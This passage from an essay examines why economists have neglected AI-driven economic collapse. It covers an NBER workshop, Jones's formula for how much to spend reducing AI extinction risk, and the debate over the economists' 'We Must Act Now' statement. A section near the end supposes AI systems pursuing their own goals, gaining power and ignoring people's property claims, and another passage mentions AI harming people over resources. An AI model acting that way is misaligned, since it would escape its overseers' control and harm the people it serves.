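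This fixes a weakness in Citrini's memo, in which the Federal Reserve, judging by bond yields, still has room to cut rates. In Aberdeen's version, monetary policy fails because it comes too late, a familiar mistake. But with interest rates at zero, governments could borrow cheaply to replace some of the lost wages, even as their tax revenue fell.

As in Imas's model, the owners' low spending reduces output only if investment also fails to absorb their savings. Aberdeen gives the scenario a low probability because it requires restrictive economic conditions.

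The 5 percent is a judgment, not the output of a model. It can't be compared directly with the 4.9 percent chance that the surveyed economists gave to negative average growth in 2025 to 2029. The economists' figure covers every cause, but it requires output to be lower after five years. A shorter contraction would be enough for Aberdeen's scenario.

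## Why economists have written little about collapse: the NBER conference of 2025 and after

Academic economists have rarely modeled a slump caused by successful AI, like the one in Aberdeen's scenario. Some had a good opportunity to do so in September 2025, when the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large network of American economists, held a two-day workshop on transformative AI at Stanford University. The University of Chicago Press published sixteen studies from the workshop as *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026). Judging by the editors' summaries, none covers the possibility that output could fall because people spend too little.

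Nobody seems to have published a count of economics papers on AI-driven collapse. The sixteen studies are a useful sample, although the organizers chose the authors.

### The assignment

Brynjolfsson, who organized the workshop with Agrawal and Korinek, opened it by asking participants to "suspend disbelief" and assume that AI had become what Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Agrawal and colleagues take this to mean millions of systems that match or beat the world's best minds in almost every field of thought, working 10 to 100 times as fast. Each author then had to work out the consequences for one area of economics.

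Tom Cunningham, who had reviewed forecasts of AI and growth, judged that about half of the papers discussed existing AI instead. The summaries give his view some support. One study, for example, estimates that 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative work, are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt if they lose their jobs.

Dividing the subject by area also made a collapse easy to miss. Citrini's story runs from jobs to spending to loans and back to jobs, so it belongs to no single area. *The Economics of Transformative AI* has no chapter on banking, monetary policy or total spending. The NBER lists the workshop under its program on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, though it also has programs on monetary economics and economic fluctuations. This suggests the organizers drew more on economists who study innovation than on those who study recessions.

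### What the sixteen studies cover

Five of the studies examine harm to a whole country or system. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet model the collapse of information described earlier. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI could make central planning more efficient than markets, which would concentrate power in whoever controls the AI. Korinek and Lee Lockwood study how governments could replace lost revenue from wage taxes, first by taxing consumption and later by taxing AI systems directly. Charles Jones calculates how much to spend on preventing extinction.

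The fifth, by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, comes closest to describing an economic decline. They find that a country that imports AI from a monopoly can end up worse off even if the AI is productive. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who earns $100 with foreign AI that costs $90, and she finds another job that pays $60. The country's income falls from $100 to $70, which is her new wage plus the $10 the firm saves. If competition cut the price of the AI to $20, the country's income would rise to $140. But the foreign supplier receives what the importing country pays, so this loss doesn't imply a fall in world output.

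Three studies deal with lost work or wages: Restrepo's, the one on adaptability, and a model in which AI may replace routine knowledge workers entirely. Betsey Stevenson asks where people would find meaning without paid work. Two studies of AI agents that trade on people's behalf cover risks such as manipulation and price collusion.

The remaining five papers study research, scientific methods, the organization of firms, personal decisions, and economic statistics. The one on statistics matters for recognizing a collapse, because measured GDP can fall when a free AI service replaces an accountant who charged $200, even though the customer gets the same tax return.

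### The price of avoiding extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up almost 4 percent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large.

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. But no amount of money is sure to remove the whole risk, so the best amount to spend also depends on how much each extra dollar helps. If $s$ is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk, then

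$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta\,\delta\,v$$

Here $\delta$ is the risk of extinction and $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones uses a risk of 1 percent, an effectiveness of 0.01 and a life worth 180 years of consumption:

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 180 = 0.018$$

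That would justify spending about 1.8 percent of GDP. In Jones's fuller model, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that amount. The main estimate of the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, even if people care only about their own lives. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the average is 8.1 percent. In a third of them, the best amount is zero, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

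The 15.8 percent doesn't fit Jones's own inputs. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost the average American about $88,000 in consumption and lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. If the units matched, Jones's main inputs would justify no spending, although a 3 percent risk would justify some.

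If spending lasts ten years, the simple estimate also shrinks, from 1.8 to about 0.18 percent of GDP a year, which is still around $50 billion for the United States. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner write in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that the world spends close to nothing on AI safety relative to its GDP. They find that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at the lowest risk estimates among AI experts. Their figure is higher partly because the loss from extinction is larger in their model, where safe AI raises growth to 30 percent a year.

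### How other economists received the calculation

Judith Chevalier, Jones's official discussant at the workshop, thought the core conclusion "seems incontrovertible", but in *Existential AI risk* (2025) she doubted that countries would pay. She used asteroids as a test case because they could also wipe out whole populations. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion to reduce its ten-year risk of losing its population to an asteroid by 0.0012 percentage points. That saves about 4,100 lives in expectation at $0.75 million each, a tenth of Jones's benchmark.

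Chevalier suggests that voters may find such small risks hard to judge, and that countries may wait for others to pay. The second problem could be worse for AI, because if one country slowed its development for safety, others might speed up theirs to get the economic benefits.

Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed discussed the paper at another NBER meeting. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he called it "admirably bold" and warned against abandoning important problems for lack of data.

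The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the workshop, was less convinced. In *I think we will be ok*, he argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, and that nobody will do this because AI is too valuable. He finds this reassuring because he thinks people have no reason to threaten the existence of something valuable to them, so AI has no reason to kill them in self-defense.

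But an AI might also harm people for reasons other than self-defense, such as competition for land or energy, or orders from a person. Gans himself considers malicious use of weaker AI a more pressing danger.

Economists at these meetings therefore treated even extinction as a legitimate topic, so distaste for disaster is a less plausible explanation for the lack of work on falling output.

### Doubt about AI and fear of ridicule

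Cunningham has suggested several reasons why economists neglect transformative AI. They may doubt that AI will progress that far, prefer questions about the present, find the theory uninteresting, or fear that colleagues will think them gullible.

Doubt about AI only partly explains why economists have neglected collapse. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expect substantial progress by 2030, but they consider the rapid scenario unlikely, and even that scenario falls short of full automation. An economist could expect impressive AI and still think a world without paid work is too remote to study. The workshop is a better test of this explanation, because the organizers told authors to set their doubts aside. At least some did, but they still didn't model a shortage of spending.

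Joel Becker, a colleague of Cunningham's at the AI evaluation group METR, objects to the preference for present-day questions, arguing in *Economists, mobilize* that studies of "yesterday's AI" are not a priority. He would rather have economists work on how soon AI could greatly speed up AI research, whether superintelligence would follow, and what governments should do about it. He undervalues studies of the present, which revealed the weak hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. But a preference for such studies does help explain why so few economists work on full automation, though not why those who do leave out spending.

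Becker also thinks economists worry about looking like cranks. He compares them to his family, who laughed when he arrived in London in March 2020 wearing gloves and masks. He knows tenured professors at top departments who privately share his view of AI, and he hopes for a "preference cascade", in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next.

The most alarming models fit this explanation. Chen's model and *The AI Layoff Trap* come from researchers outside economics departments, who may have less to fear from economists' opinions but may also be less familiar with the standard objections. Fear of ridicule can't be the whole explanation, because Imas, Fornaro and Wolf are economists who have written about weak demand under their own names.

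### Journals and missing data

Growiec blames the journals. He reports in *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* that editors rejected *The Economics of p(doom)* seven times without sending it to referees. *Futures*, which specializes in studying the future, decided that the topic was outside its scope. When another journal did send the paper to referees, one complained that the probabilities of extinction were subjective and lacked empirical support.

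Growiec replies that nobody could measure such a probability from past cases, since humanity would have gone extinct in them. He adds that the paper's main argument holds even if the probability is very small. The referee's complaint would be a good reason to distrust a precise forecast, but not to reject a calculation that works across a wide range of risks.

This is one author's account of one paper, but other papers on bleak outcomes have been published. Jones's 2024 article on weighing growth against the risk of extinction appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a leading journal. Prettner's earlier work with Gasteiger, in which robots halt growth, also appeared in a journal.

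Economists also usually circulate working papers long before a journal accepts them. If rejections were the main obstacle, many unpublished drafts about collapse should exist, and few seem to. But some economists may never write a draft if they expect a rejection, particularly those who need publications to keep their jobs.

A shortage of data makes publication harder. Journals prefer empirical work, but Growiec points out that AI advances so quickly that the data are already out of date when they become available. By the time researchers understand the effects of GPT-3, people are using GPT-5.

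Even basic measurements are in dispute. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed each job is to AI. The measures differed most for the jobs that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

Missing data can explain why economists hesitate to give a probability of collapse, but not why they have built so few models of it. They have written many models of an economy that grows by 30 percent a year, and nobody has data on that either. They also know much more about what people do when they lose income than about what would happen if machines did all research.

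### Theory that seems to settle the question

Some economists may find the theory uninteresting because the most extreme outcomes leave little to analyze, although the outcomes in between leave plenty. Economists study how people use scarce resources, and in the Dallas Fed's most extreme scenarios scarcity ends or humans go extinct. Between those extremes, Restrepo and his discussants disagree about whether workers would lose from full automation, and in Fornaro and Wolf's model the same technology can cause a boom or a slump, depending on the central bank.

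A stronger objection is that basic theory has already ruled out a collapse. Albrecht, Flight and Cowen used that theory in their replies to Citrini to argue that production creates income and that prices or investment would adjust. Economists have also spent two centuries correcting the mistaken idea that machines destroy jobs and impoverish everyone, so a new version can easily sound like the same mistake.

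Models in which output falls show that theory doesn't rule out a collapse, but they need strong assumptions. In *Robots Are Us*, owners of capital must leave almost nothing to their children. In Imas's model, they must run out of profitable investments. In *Immiserizing Automation*, the machines must be only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. An economist can reasonably conclude from this that a collapse is unlikely.

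Specialization may explain more of the gap than any single belief. Growth models leave out idle workers, while recession models usually treat technology as a slowly changing background condition. Studying a demand shortfall under transformative AI requires combining the two, as Fornaro and Wolf do. This explanation seems untested, but it is consistent with the workshop's lack of chapters on spending and banking.

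### Assumptions that may hide the danger

Some AI safety researchers think economists have written little about collapse because of the concepts they use. Most growth models divide the economy into people, who work and consume, and capital, which people own. An AI that can run a company, copy itself and pursue its own goals doesn't fit either category. Economists who classify it as capital implicitly assume that its owners will keep control of it.

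The same critics point out that most models take property rights for granted, so a person without wages can live on dividends forever. But a shareholding is an entry in a database, and it has value only as long as a government is able and willing to enforce it. If AI systems or a few of their owners gained most of the power, they could ignore other people's claims.

This is a good objection to the hope that people could live on investments once their wages had gone, but it gives less support to the claim that output would collapse. If AI systems owned money and spent it on their own projects, they could replace human customers, so factories would stay busy and GDP could boom even while people starved.

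Dropping the usual assumptions also doesn't yield a prediction by itself. A model in which AI systems own property, or can seize it, could produce almost any result until someone specified the systems' goals and how much power they had. This may be another reason economists avoid such models, but it doesn't make the usual assumptions true.

### Whether the silence is a considered judgment

A more charitable explanation is that economists have thought about collapse and don't expect it. In June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists about AI and jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net gains, according to a Platformer article excerpted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Spending would normally collapse only if many people lost their pay, so economists who don't expect many lost jobs have little reason to study such a collapse.

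Noah Smith adds on Noahpinion that people who build AI have a poor record of predicting its effects on work. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted that it would replace human radiologists within a few years, but hiring and pay for radiologists went up. Smith also notes that, in mid-2026, employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT.

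These are good reasons to doubt a collapse in the next year or two, but they apply less to AI that could do most paid work, which the workshop's contributors had to assume. Economists who had considered a collapse in demand and rejected it would probably have explained why, yet Imas found no such explanation in the growth papers he read. The fullest explanations came in the replies to Citrini, which economists wrote quickly for a general audience. Their doubt about a collapse therefore looks more like a judgment most economists had never needed to write down than the conclusion of a long debate.

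### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, the workshop's three organizers and Cunningham released a four-sentence statement that suggests many economists felt unprepared. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement with more than 200 signatures, sixteen of them from Nobel Prize winners. Two days later the statement had almost 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

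The signatories agreed that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They named large-scale job losses as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans".

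The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* lists Acemoglu, Stiglitz, Krugman and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke among the signatories. Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

The statement includes no warning about falling output, a financial crash or a shortage of demand. Krugman and Cowen signed it five months after rejecting Citrini's scenario. Acemoglu signed although he had estimated only tiny productivity gains from AI. He objects to the industry's focus on artificial general intelligence, which he calls "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". The signatures therefore show broad concern about the speed of change and its effects on work, not a belief in collapse.

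They also suggest that fear of ridicule had weakened by mid-2026, at least for the claim that AI could transform the economy. But signing a four-sentence statement takes much less work than spending two years on a model.

The sharpest criticism came from economists who thought it was too early to act. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected to asking policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine.

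Smith refused to sign because the statement proposed no policies, and he didn't want to lend his name to whatever proposals might follow. He thinks it's impossible to steer technology toward helping workers, since inventors can't know whether a general technology will help workers or replace them. Smith suspects that Acemoglu, who helped revise the statement, wrote the part about steering.

Smith's objection applies to steering companies toward inventing particular kinds of AI. It has less force against preparing for job losses, because a government can improve unemployment insurance without knowing what the next model will be able to do.

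Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for fifteen years, also declined to sign the letter. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he complains that it lists the harms of AI before its benefits and favors controlling a technology before anyone knows its effects. He published his own version, calling on leaders to build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" to problems as they appear.

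The political scientist Dave Karpf makes nearly the opposite complaint. He writes in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements* that the AI industry relies on a steady supply of dramatic stories about its technology, and that open letters help provide them. Executives at AI companies had an obvious interest in signing. But that interest can't explain why Acemoglu signed, since he accuses those companies of trying to replace people.

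McAfee's version is closer to the original than it seems from the dispute, because a quick response also takes preparation. A benefit system that expands automatically when wages fall would have to be set up in advance, but it would cost little extra if wages never fell.
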